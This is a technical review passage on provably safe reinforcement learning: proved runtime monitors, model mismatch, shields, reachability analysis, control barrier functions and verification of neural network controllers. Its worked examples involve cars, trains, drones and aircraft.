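The monitored agent performed poorly as a cruise control. After 100,000 steps, it held a steady distance in 3.7% of runs and fell behind in the rest. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than the unmonitored agent, but their figures show that it fell behind more often. They are right that it held a steady distance more often, in 473 runs compared with 72.

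Much of that advantage may come from having more runs that didn't crash. After 100,000 steps, the unmonitored agent avoided a crash in 2,356 runs and held steady in 3.1% of them, close to the monitored agent's 3.7%. After 10,000 steps, the unmonitored agent's share was higher, at 4.0% against 2.4%. These comparisons are rough because the agents survived from different starting states, but they suggest that the monitor mostly turned crashes into runs that fell behind. Fulton and Platzer also report that learning was more efficient with the monitor, and they describe the experiments as preliminary.

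The monitor is probably not the main reason the agent followed the leader poorly, because the proved model lets the follower match the leader's speed and stay there. The agent was a basic Q-learner on a coarse grid of states, and it was still improving with more training. Hunt and colleagues used a stronger algorithm on another cruise-control task, with images as input. Their monitored agent ended with a reward of 967, compared with 529 for the same algorithm without a monitor, and took no unsafe actions during training.

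In both experiments the proof ruled out crashes, while the quality of the driving depended on the reward and the learning algorithm. Theorem provers can also help make an agent useful, but this takes a different kind of proof. Mitsch suggests starting from a liveness proof, which shows that a system can reach a goal, such as getting through an intersection with cross-traffic. Such a proof contains either a strategy, which the agent could start by imitating, or a measure of progress, which could become part of the reward.

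Mitsch also proposes rewarding the agent based on the margin by which each decision satisfies the monitor. For the car at 20 m/s with 45 metres left, accelerating would score 45 − 54.35 = −9.35 metres, so the agent could learn that this is a bad decision without crashing. If the designer weights this reward term badly, the car may drive worse, but the monitor still blocks the same actions.

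## What happens when the world departs from the proved model

The chief objection to verifiably safe reinforcement learning is that its safety theorem holds only while the environment matches the model. Suppose the car from the earlier examples is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 metres from an obstacle. In the model, full braking at 5 m/s² stops it 5 metres short. On a wet road, the same brakes might deliver only 3 m/s². The car would then need 66.7 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 3 × 45) ≈ 11.4 m/s, or 41 km/h, even though the proof was valid and the agent obeyed the constraint throughout.

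The simplest response is to use a model that allows more behaviour, such as a range of braking rates instead of a single one. A range from 3 to 5 m/s² would have covered the wet road. But the look-ahead constraint would then require a gap of 83.75 metres instead of 54.35 for an agent travelling at 20 m/s to accelerate, even in dry weather, and the proof still wouldn't cover ice. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect a wrong model while the agent is running, or to start with a cautious model and relax it as evidence comes in.

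### Detecting a mismatch one step late

KeYmaera X can derive a model monitor from the same proved formula as the controller monitor. It compares the state before a decision with the state at the next one, and is true only if the model can explain the change. Fulton and Platzer give the example of a car at position p with speed v, which can either accelerate at A or coast. After t seconds, the new position p⁺ and speed v⁺ must satisfy

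> if the car accelerated: v⁺ = v + At and p⁺ = p + vt + At²/2
>
> if it coasted: v⁺ = v and p⁺ = p + vt

On a real car, sensor noise would make such exact equations fail at almost every step. Engineers would need a model with explicit error terms, so that the monitor checks whether values fall within a range.

A model monitor can only check motion that has already happened. On the wet road, the first evidence of a mismatch comes after half a second of braking, when the car is moving at 18.5 m/s instead of the predicted 17.5. By then the car needs 57 metres to stop and has only 35. It could still stop if the monitor detected the weak braking with 100 metres left, so the warning's usefulness depends on how much room the agent has when the model fails.

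Fulton and Platzer let the agent take any action after a mismatch because the proof no longer applies, so there is no justification for restricting the agent to the actions the proof covered. Sometimes this is clearly right. On ice, the only way to avoid a collision may be to steer around the obstacle, which a model of straight-line braking doesn't include. On the wet road it seems wrong, because full braking is still the better of the car's two actions and speculation allows the agent to accelerate instead. The algorithm of Hunt and colleagues would keep the car braking because it enforces the controller monitor even after a mismatch. Neither algorithm guarantees safety in this situation.

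The guarantee also does not automatically return when the model fits again. The safety proof needs the loop invariant to hold at the start of every cycle. A jolt that moves the car two metres towards the obstacle can break the invariant by leaving the car too little room to brake. The car may then crash even if its motion fits the model perfectly after the jolt.

### Crashes under injected errors

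Fulton and Platzer tested this on their simulated cruise control by making the simulator depart from the model. With a probability of 5%, it shifted the relative position of the two cars by two units. They ran the learned policies from the same 12,848 starting states as before. The agent trained with monitors crashed from 3 of these states after 1,000 training steps, 7 after 10,000 and 5 after 100,000. Without monitors, the agent crashed from between 10,546 and 10,950 of them. Fulton and Platzer attribute all the monitored agent's crashes to the injected faults.

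These low counts are less reassuring than they look, because the monitored agent fell behind the leader in at least 96% of its runs, and a shift of two units seldom matters when the car is far behind. A cruise control that kept up with the leader would follow more closely and have less room for error.

In a variant, Fulton and Platzer turn the true-or-false monitor into a number that measures how far the current state is from what the model can explain, and reward the agent for reducing that number while it speculates. The agent should then learn to steer back to states where the proof applies. They compared the two versions at three levels of perturbation, given as percentages, but did not make clear whether these refer to the chance of a disturbance or its size.

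| Perturbation | Crashing states, original algorithm | Crashing states, distance-to-model reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

The variant did slightly better each time, but with counts this small the differences could be due to chance. No theorem guarantees that an agent rewarded in this way will return to a modelled state before it crashes.

### Keeping every model that still fits

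In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer start with several proved models instead of one. At each step, their algorithm discards every model whose model monitor rejects the last change of state. It then permits only actions that every remaining model's controller monitor accepts.

Suppose the car starts with two models, one with brakes of 5 m/s² and the other with brakes of 3 m/s². Until it first brakes, it must satisfy the stricter constraint, which allows it to accelerate from 20 m/s only if it has 83.75 metres clear. If half a second of braking slows it to 17.5 m/s, the algorithm discards the model with weak brakes, and the gap required to accelerate from the new speed drops from 66 to 43 metres. If the car slows only to 18.5 m/s, the algorithm discards the model with strong brakes, and the car was safe throughout because it never relied on them.

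Accelerating would not have shown which model was accurate, since both predict the same motion. Fulton and Platzer therefore also give a version that sometimes requires an informative action, one that is safe in all remaining models and would refute at least one of them. Here the car would test its brakes while it still had plenty of room. They prove that if every wrong model has such an action in every state, the algorithm eventually keeps only the accurate model, with probability 1.

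By the safety theorem, every state the agent visits is safe if one of the starting models is accurate. An accurate model's monitor never rejects a real change of state, so the algorithm never discards that model. Every permitted action has therefore passed the accurate model's controller monitor, and safety follows by the usual induction.

Adding models makes it harder to ensure that a permitted action always exists. If the pilot must climb under one model of an approaching aircraft and descend under another, no action passes both monitors.

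If none of the starting models is accurate, the theorem doesn't apply. In the published listing, once observations have refuted every model, every action passes the test "safe in all remaining models" because no models remain. The agent then has as much freedom as in justified speculative control.

### Changing the equations and the proof together

Each model in the set needs its own proof, and writing them all by hand would be slow. Fulton and Platzer generate the proofs with verification-preserving model updates. An update takes a formula and its KeYmaera X proof script, and produces a changed formula and a script that proves it.

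An update can change the equations in `plant` to fit data, because they are an assumption about the world. It then has to derive the rules in `ctrl` again, because they follow from those equations and the safety property.

The simplest update replaces a symbol in the model with a measured number. For a car approaching an obstacle, the proof script supplies the invariant that the gap is greater than v²/2B, where v is the car's speed and B is its braking rate, and leaves the rest to automatic search. Replacing B with the measured rate in both the formula and the script gives a new proved model. Another update adds a disturbance to the equations and widens the controller's safety margins to match. A third makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle and requires the controller to stay clear of the whole circle. For some systems with linear equations, an update can compute the equations, a controller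 and a proof from recorded data, without an initial model. Because of the computation involved, these updates are easiest to apply before the system goes into use.

Fulton and Platzer tested the approach on a cruise control whose real acceleration was the commanded acceleration multiplied by an unknown factor. The factor stayed the same within an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps, the agent with several models never crashed, while the agent using justified speculative control crashed 204 times and earned less reward.

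In the earlier test of speculation, the model was right most of the time, and occasional jolts caused a handful of crashes. Here, the model was wrong in the same direction throughout an episode, and speculation went badly much more often. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because one covers training and the other covers finished policies, but a persistent error like worn brakes is also the more realistic worry.

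In the other case study, a car crosses an intersection with another car in it and then reaches a crosswalk, where a pedestrian may step into the road. The algorithm restores the full set of models between the two tasks, because a model that was wrong at the intersection may be right at the crosswalk. This is safe only if every state in which the first task can end is a safe start for the second. Eliminating models helps little at the crosswalk. A pedestrian who has stayed on the pavement so far fits both the model in which they stay there and the one in which they cross later, so the car has to allow for both.

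### Proving a whole family of models

A finite list of models cannot include every possible braking strength. Feng and colleagues instead leave the unknown quantities in the formula as symbols and prove it for all values within certain bounds. In one of their models, a train's controller commands an acceleration u, but the train actually accelerates at

> a = θu + φ

where θ and φ are unknown. The controller has a lower bound θ_low on θ and an upper bound φ_high on φ. It relies only on the braking rate that these bounds guarantee, which is θ_low·B − φ_high.

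For example, if B is 5 m/s², θ_low is 0.6 and φ_high is 0.5, the train has a guaranteed braking rate of 2.5 m/s² and needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements then raise θ_low to 0.9 and lower φ_high to 0.1, the guaranteed rate rises to 4.4 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to about 45 metres. The proof doesn't have to be redone, because it covers every value of the bounds. Feng and colleagues also require a proof that tightening a bound never turns a safe state into an unsafe one, so that the train can't lose its guarantee when new measurements tighten the bounds.

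The unknown can also be a function, such as the effect of the track's slope at each position. The engineers then have to supply a limit k on how much the effect can change per metre. A measurement at one point bounds the effect at any other point, with an extra allowance of k times the distance between them. This handles tracks that no list of models could cover.

#### The error budget

Measurements are noisy, so a bound based on them may be wrong. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a measured value plus a margin of σz is a valid upper bound except with a small probability ε, where z depends on ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, z is about 5.6. With σ = 0.2 m/s², a single measurement needs a margin of 1.12 m/s², which is too large to be very useful. The average of 25 measurements at the same place needs a margin of only 0.22 m/s². On a moving train, however, older measurements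 come from further back along the track and need a larger allowance for distance, so averaging more of them doesn't always help.

Every new bound uses up part of a fixed safety budget. The chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances, so a budget of 10⁻⁷ allows ten bounds at 10⁻⁸ each. When the budget runs out, the train keeps its current bounds. It may then drive more cautiously than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is now the total budget. The agent decides how to use the budget and can learn a good strategy by trial and error.

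The agent may not choose measurements by their values. Suppose each measurement has a 1% chance of making the slope look dangerously favourable, and the agent takes 100 and uses the most favourable one. The chance that at least one is misleading is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%, but the calculated risk would still be 1%. Feng and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which a scientist runs many tests and reports only the one that worked. The agent therefore weights measurements based on where the train took them, without access to their values.

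The agent also can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. By then, the train's position depends partly on what the measurement showed, because a favourable value would have let the train accelerate. An agent that chose measurements based on the train's position could therefore still indirectly select favourable ones.

#### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested their shields on four simulated tasks, one of them in two settings. They compared agents with no shield, with a shield that had fixed bounds, and with a shield that tightened its bounds. The figures are averages over three training runs.

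| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes after training, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed bounds | Reward, tightened bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 110.7 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes and little noise | 102.7 | 0 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on varied tracks, regular slopes and more noise | 94.3 | 0.7 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
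| Robot crossing a river | 325.7 | 0.7 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987.0 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither kind of shielded agent crashed in any of the tasks. Tightening the bounds recovered much of the reward lost with the fixed shield, and nearly all of it for the aircraft.

In the river task, a robot has to find a bridge at night and can detect it only from nearby with its lamp on. The bridge's position is unknown, which affects what counts as safe but not how the robot moves. The robot never learned to cross with fixed bounds, but with updated bounds it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. In the aircraft task, the intruder may or may not be following the advice of its own collision avoidance system. The agent must treat it as hostile until observations suggest that it is cooperating, and can then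 avoid it with a gentler manoeuvre.

The absence of crashes supports the statistics and the software, but the simulators produced the kind of noise and slopes that the proofs assume. A real sensor might drift in one direction for an hour, and averaging its readings would not remove the error. The probability of failure also adds up over time. In the three tasks where each episode took place in a new environment, the allowed probability of failure was 10⁻⁷ per episode, or up to 4 in 10,000 over 4,000 episodes.

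### Learning the probabilities of a random environment

In some environments the unknowns are probabilities, such as how often a robot's wheels slip. The model is then a Markov decision process, and a shield computed from it blocks actions that make an accident too likely. Two papers from 2026, neither of which uses a machine-checked proof, study what happens when engineers have to estimate the probabilities before computing the shield.

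*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries every action in every state many times in a simulator. For each possible result, the method computes an interval that should contain the true probability, and it builds the shield for the worst case within these intervals. Suppose the wheels slip in 2 out of 100 trials of an action. The best single estimate is 2%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 7%. If the limit is 5%, a shield based on the single estimate allows the action, but one based on the interval blocks it. With 200 slips in 10,000 trials, the interval narrows to about 1.7% to 2.3%, and both shields allow the action.

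In the experiments, the intervals all contain the true values with 95% confidence. If they do, the shield guarantees that the chance of the agent ever violating the safety property is at most a limit set by the designer. It does this by tracking, throughout the run, how much of the permitted risk remains.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Their shields met the required safety level whenever there was enough data to build one. In one Pacman version, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit in the worst case. Shields based on single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety level with small and moderate samples. The measured safety rates are rough because each comes from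 only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs.

No amount of sampling can prove that an event is impossible. If a robot never falls over in 10,000 trials, a 95% confidence interval still allows a probability of falling of about 1 in 2,700 per trial. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore need to know in advance either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that a possible transition can have.

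Their method also needs a simulator that can try dangerous actions in any state. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) do without such a simulator and estimate the probabilities while the agent learns. They assume the designer knows which transitions are possible. By default, they recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes.

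A cautious shield blocks actions it has little data on, so the agent never collects the data that would show them to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. Their default method for estimating intervals also offers no guarantee for a finite amount of data, and their shield calculates the risk from each state without counting the risks the agent has already taken.

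With the limit set at 5%, the final policies were unsafe in 0% to 4.5% of episodes in four of the five test environments, averaged over 100 repetitions. In the fifth, where one aircraft must avoid another, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe. There, the shield often found no action that met the limit and fell back on the ones closest to the safest available.

How far ahead the shield looked also mattered. In one environment, the agent has to choose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, and each takes 100 steps. When the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, it let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. When it looked at least 100 steps ahead, no episodes were unsafe. A proof with a loop invariant doesn't have this problem because it covers any number of steps.

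### When the agent misjudges where things are

A monitor can also fail because it receives the wrong state. A real car has to estimate the obstacle's position from cameras and other sensors, and that estimate can be wrong. In Hunt and colleagues' system, a neural network called the object detector finds the position of every object in each image that matters for safety, and the controller monitor uses these positions.

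The guarantee depends on every detected position being within a distance ε of the true one. The proof can then allow for the error by requiring a larger margin. If ε is 2 metres and the detector places the obstacle 55 metres away, the true distance may be only 53 metres, which is less than the 54.35 metres required at 20 m/s, so the car is not allowed to accelerate.

Hunt and colleagues call this a strong assumption. In the version of their paper published in 2021, they concede that no method exists to verify that an object detector meets it. They also know of no compelling evidence that errors of this kind are the only ones that matter. For instance, if the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no position to add a margin to. But they point out that nobody can guarantee safety without some assumption about how vision fails, and that small errors in position are among the most common failures.

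The detector was trained on artificial images, made by pasting a picture of each relevant object onto a background at different places and angles. Speed and direction came from separate sensors. Objects that affect only the reward need no detector, because the agent can learn about them from the full image.

The four test environments were a board where the agent collects Xs and avoids Os, a cruise control, a robot that must reach a goal among hazards, and a robot that cleans up messes among obstacles. The table compares a standard learning algorithm with and without the monitor, using medians over at least four runs.

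| Environment | Unsafe actions, no monitor | Unsafe actions, monitor | Final reward, no monitor | Final reward, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xs and Os | 14,108 | 0 | 10 | 14.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Goal among hazards | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

Hunt and colleagues designed the cleaning task to reward unsafe behaviour. When the robot hits an obstacle, new messes replace it, and the robot can earn rewards for cleaning them up. The monitor prevents this strategy without changing the reward. The last two tasks were hard for both agents, so their similar rewards on those tasks are weak evidence of how much the monitor reduces reward.

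The experiments show that a proved constraint can work with positions that a neural network extracts from images. They are a weak test of the assumption about ε, because the images are simple drawings and the objects look just like the ones the detector was trained on. A street in heavy rain, with kinds of vehicles the detector has never processed, would be a much harder test.

### What each reply still assumes

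| Reply | What still has to be true |
|---|---|
| Model monitor with speculation | The warning comes while there is still time to act, and the agent's unproved choices turn out to be safe |
| Several proved models | At least one is accurate, and some action is always safe in all that remain |
| Proved family with measured bounds | The equations have the right form, the engineers' limits on the unknowns are correct, and the noise follows the stated distribution |
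| Shields from estimated probabilities | The designer knows which transitions are possible, or how rare a possible one can be, and the samples come from an environment that behaves like the real one |
| Margin for detection errors | The detector misses no relevant object and places each one within ε of its true position |

Engineers can check some of these assumptions much better than others. They can measure how well a car brakes on wet and icy roads and choose generous bounds, so a proof that covers a range of braking rates is an improvement over one that assumes an exact rate. It is much harder to show that a list of possible events is complete, or that a detector will never miss a pedestrian. For agents that rely on cameras, perception therefore looks like the weakest part of the guarantee.

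## Other routes to a guarantee: shields, reachable sets, barrier functions and verified networks

KeYmaera X can prove that a constraint is sufficient to keep a system safe for unlimited time, but an engineer has to write the model as a hybrid program and often supply the loop invariant. Other methods automatically compute something equivalent to an invariant, or check a trained controller directly. Like theorem proving, they depend on an accurate environment model.

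### Computing a shield by solving a game

Könighofer and colleagues describe how to compute a shield for a model with a finite number of states. They treat the agent and its environment as players in a game, where at each step the agent picks an action and the environment then picks any result that the model allows. An agent that can stay safe against the worst possible opponent is safe whatever the environment does. A state is dangerous if the environment can force an accident from it no matter what the agent does, and safe otherwise.

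A drone flies in a row of five cells, with a building in cell 5. At each step it can fly one cell west, hover, or fly one cell east. The wind may then push it east, by up to one cell if it started the step in cell 1 or 2, and by up to two cells if it started in cell 3 or 4. The table shows where it may end up.

| Start | Fly west | Hover | Fly east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | not possible | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
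| Cell 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |
| Cell 3 | 2, 3 or 4 | 3, 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Cell 4 | 3, 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 5 |

The algorithm works backwards from the accident:

1. Start with the set {5}.
2. Add every cell where each available action might end in the set. In cell 4, all three actions might end in 5, so cell 4 is dangerous. In cell 3, flying west can't end in 5, so cell 3 stays out for now.
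3. Repeat with {4, 5}. Flying west from cell 3 might end in 4, so cell 3 is dangerous too.
4. Repeat with {3, 4, 5}. Cell 2 still has a good action, since flying west ends in 1 or 2, and so does cell 1, where the drone can hover. Nothing changes, so the algorithm stops.

Cells 1 and 2 are safe. The shield lets the drone hover in cell 1 and fly west from cell 2, and blocks every other action. It blocks hovering in cell 2 even though a drone that hovered there and then tried to escape could not crash until two steps later.

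The set {1, 2} plays the same role as a loop invariant, since it excludes the building and every permitted action keeps the drone in the set. The algorithm found the set automatically and also established that a permitted action always exists, which engineers using KeYmaera X have to prove separately. The shield is as permissive as possible because it blocks an action only if the environment could then force an accident.

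The running time is proportional to the size of the model, but models grow quickly. A system described by six quantities with 100 possible values each has 10¹² states. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, and they recommend leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. A continuous system must first be divided into cells, and the guarantee carries over only if each transition in the model accounts for every position within the cell.

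### When no action is completely safe

The game treats a gust that comes every minute the same as one that comes once a year. If the two-cell gust were possible in all the drone's cells, every cell would be dangerous and no shield would exist. Probabilistic shields avoid this by using a Markov decision process. For each action, they compute the probability of an accident within a fixed number of steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as it can afterwards. They block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. The number of steps must be limited because an event with a small but constant chance at every step is almost certain to happen eventually.

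In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone delivers a package near a building, and in each cell the wind has a 5% chance of displacing it. Shields with thresholds of 3% and 5% over 20 steps let the drone fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. With a threshold of zero, it flew all the way around the building. The agents with 3% and 5% thresholds learned faster and collected more reward than those with a threshold of zero or no shield.

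These thresholds do not limit the total risk. Suppose a robot makes four decisions, each between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of an accident, and the threshold is 10%. At every step the shield permits the risky action, because the risk from then on would be only 10% if the robot made all its later choices safely. A robot that always takes the risky action has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

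Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can fully repair this without blocking some policies that meet the limit. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room has a safe action and an unsafe one that always causes an accident. The limit on the probability of an accident is 50%. A policy that takes the unsafe action only in the left room meets the limit, as does one that takes it only in the right room, but a policy that takes it in both always has an accident. A shield's decision depends only on the room the robot is in, so it is the same for all three policies. Permitting the unsafe action in both rooms lets the third policy exceed the limit, while blocking it in either room interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

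One proposal is a shield that permits as much as it can while keeping the total risk within a limit. A cautious version assumes the worst about what the policy might have done elsewhere, but in experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. Another version starts from recorded histories of what the agent did and adds permissions one at a time, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. It was much more permissive and still safe, although it may need many recorded histories.

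Shields have also become easier to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes shields and connects them to standard reinforcement learning software. In the paper's example, the user provides a model file, asks for the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, sets a threshold of 5%, and writes a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. TempestPy uses algorithms that bound each probability rigorously, but it still evaluates actions one at a time.

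Someone still has to write the model, which Pranger and Könighofer say can take considerable effort and expertise. Their library generates models automatically for a collection of small grid worlds, but not for a real warehouse. Some researchers try to avoid needing a model of the dynamics. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) use learned estimates of risk instead, which reduce violations but don't rule them out.

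### Enclosing every state the system can reach

Reachability analysis works with continuous states. It starts from a set of possible initial states and calculates a set that contains every state the system can be in at the next decision. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If there are no unsafe states in these sets or in the motion between them, the system is safe for as many steps as the calculation covers.

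Suppose a car is between 0 and 1 metre along a road, its speed is between 19 and 20 m/s, and its controller brakes at 5 m/s². Half a second later, its speed is between 16.5 and 17.5 m/s and its position is between 8.875 and 10.375 metres. The simplest enclosure is the rectangle of all combinations of these speeds and positions, but the car cannot reach a third of it. For example, a car now moving at 17.5 m/s started at 20 m/s, so its position must be at least 9.375 metres, yet the rectangle includes that speed at 8.875 metres.

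Including too many states can make the analysis reject a safe controller, but not accept an unsafe one. The excess can grow with each step, because the next calculation starts from a set that is already too large. Researchers therefore use shapes that fit more closely. A common choice is the zonotope, defined in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) as

> Z = {c + Gξ : every entry of ξ is between −1 and 1}

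Here c is the centre, and each column of the matrix G is a direction in which the set extends. For the car, c is (9.625, 17) and the columns are (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.5). The result is a slanted parallelogram that contains exactly the reachable combinations. If the equations of motion are linear, a computer can calculate the next zonotope with a matrix multiplication and an addition for each source of uncertainty. For nonlinear equations, engineers need a linear approximation and an allowance for its error.

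The same calculation can filter a learning agent's actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) permits an action if all the states it can lead to at the next step are in a control invariant set, which is a set of safe states where the system can always remain. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such a filter usually permits too few actions, because the enclosure of the next states is usually too large.

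Someone still has to find the invariant set. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) approximates the largest such set from inside and outside for systems whose equations include a neural network. Its method divides the possible actions into finitely many groups and needs to test only one action from each.

Such a calculation normally covers a limited time, but Kresse and colleagues give a condition under which the result extends to unlimited time. If the states enclosed at one step all lie within the set for the step before, and all the states enclosed up to that point are safe, the system can never reach a state that the analysis hasn't covered. The forward calculation has then produced an invariant.

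Kresse and colleagues also developed ReachECO, an algorithm that tries to repair a controller when verification fails. It applies to controllers that divide the states into a finite number of cells and take the same action throughout each cell. When the analysis reaches an unsafe state, ReachECO searches backward one step at a time for an action that would have avoided it. It changes the controller only in the cells that need it, then checks everything the change might have affected. They used it to repair unsafe controllers in three benchmark tasks, including cruise control. If ReachECO finds no repair, the controller may still be safe, because the enclosing sets may have been too large.

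### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives each state x a number h(x), which is zero or more in the states where the system is allowed to be. Yun and colleagues consider systems of the form x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. An action is permitted if

> ∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which h changes under action u. The function α is zero at zero and increases from there. The inequality therefore lets h fall while it is large, but not once it reaches zero, so h never becomes negative.

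For a car approaching an obstacle, a suitable choice is the spare distance, h = gap − v²/2B. It changes at the rate −v(1 + a/B), where a is the acceleration. With α(h) = κh, the inequality becomes

> a ≤ B(κh/v − 1)

If v = 20 m/s, B = 5 m/s² and κ = 1 per second, then at a gap of 60 metres h is 20 and the car may hold its speed. At 45 metres, h is 5 and the car has to brake at 3.75 m/s² or more. At 40 metres, h is 0 and it has to brake fully. The constraint tightens gradually, and a computer can enforce it quickly because the inequality is linear in the action.

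All of this depends on h being a valid barrier function, which means that in every state where h is at least zero, some available action satisfies the inequality. Suppose a designer chose the gap as h. Its rate of change is −v whatever action the car takes, so the inequality becomes κ × gap ≥ v. At 20 m/s with a gap of 10 metres, this is false for every action, including full braking. This is the same mistake as the position constraint at the start of this report.

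Even a valid barrier function can be insufficient for a real controller, because the inequality has to hold at every instant. If κ is 10, the inequality lets the car accelerate at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 metres. If the controller decides only every half second, the car then hits the obstacle at 9.7 m/s, just as it did under the braking-distance constraint. Yun and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires a sufficiently fast control rate.

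#### Learned barriers

Finding h by hand is hard for complicated systems, so many researchers train a neural network to be the barrier function. Training lowers the error at sampled states but doesn't guarantee anything about the states in between. Until somebody verifies the network, its designers are only assuming that the constraint the agent follows is sufficient. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out that some work on learned barriers omits verification.

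Verification is possible but takes a lot of computation. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) describes exact methods as difficult to scale to large state spaces and deep networks. Two papers from 2025 address this problem. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a valid barrier, so its algorithm can also show that a proposed barrier is invalid. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses linear bounds on the network instead.

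Most methods alternate between training a candidate barrier and verifying it. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) combine the two steps in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*. They compute the training error over whole sets of states rather than sampled points, so an error of exactly zero proves that the barrier is valid. Their barriers apply to systems without a choice of action, such as a car whose controller is already fixed.

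#### Simulating an escape instead of finding a barrier

Yun and colleagues start with a small set of states rather than searching for a large invariant set. In these states, such as those close to steady flight, a simple controller provably keeps the system safe forever. They then train a backup policy to return to this set as quickly as possible. At each decision, a computer simulates the backup policy from the current state. If the simulated system reaches the small set in time without an accident, the current state belongs to a larger invariant set. A barrier inequality derived from the simulation then restricts the agent to actions after which the backup policy can still return the system safely to the small set.

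For the car, the backup policy could be full braking, and the small set could be all states where the car is stationary in front of the obstacle. A learned backup policy doesn't need to be verified separately, because a bad one only shrinks the set of states from which the simulation succeeds.

In the hardest test, a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables had to follow a vertical loop that went above a ceiling the quadrotor was not allowed to cross. The agent stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 test episodes, with an average position error of 0.59 metres. With a hand-designed backup policy it was equally safe, but the error was 1.34 metres. An agent with an ordinary barrier function was also safe, but its error was 3.71 metres. A Lagrangian method stayed below the ceiling in only 58.6% of episodes.

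When Yun and colleagues removed the safety layer after training, no episode was safe. When they trained without the layer and added it afterwards, every episode was safe but tracking was 41% to 45% worse. Training took about 13 hours on one graphics processor, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. These times are practical for a drone, and ten state variables is a lot for a method with this kind of guarantee. But the theorem assumes that the equations of motion are exact and deterministic, which isn't true for a drone in gusty wind. The software also checks the simulated escape only at a finite number of moments, so the guarantee needs further assumptions about the motion between them.

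### Verifying the trained network itself

A monitor or shield has to stay on while the agent is in use. Teuber and colleagues remove the need for one by proving that a trained network never takes an action that the monitor would reject. They start with a formula proved in differential dynamic logic and derive its controller monitor, as Fulton and Platzer do. If g(x) is the network's action in state x, the remaining claim is

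> for every state x in the loop invariant, the monitor accepts g(x)

If this is true, the network behaves like one of the controllers that the original proof covers. The proof's guarantee of safety for unlimited time then applies to the network, and nobody has to analyse the network and the equations of motion together.

Suppose a toy network makes a car accelerate if the gap is more than 3v + 1 metres and brake otherwise. With the usual numbers, the look-ahead constraint requires a gap of 0.1v² + 0.7v + 0.35 metres. At speeds up to about 23.3 m/s, the network's threshold is higher than this, so its decisions pass the monitor. At 40 m/s, the network accelerates with a gap of 122 metres, although the constraint requires 188.35. A verifier would report all such combinations of speed and gap as a counterexample region.

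Real networks are harder to check. Standard verification programs handle linear conditions well on networks of ReLU neurons, which compute max(0, x) and so make the network piecewise linear. But constraints about stopping contain squared terms. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate the curved conditions with straight segments, run a standard program on the resulting pieces, and test each apparent counterexample against the exact condition. This removes false alarms without missing real errors.

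#### The collision avoidance networks

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to neural networks that other researchers had built to give vertical advice in ACAS X. Each previous advisory had its own network, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. Teuber and colleagues took the safety condition from Jeannin and colleagues' proof, considered intruders in level flight and ignored the "clear of conflict" advisory.

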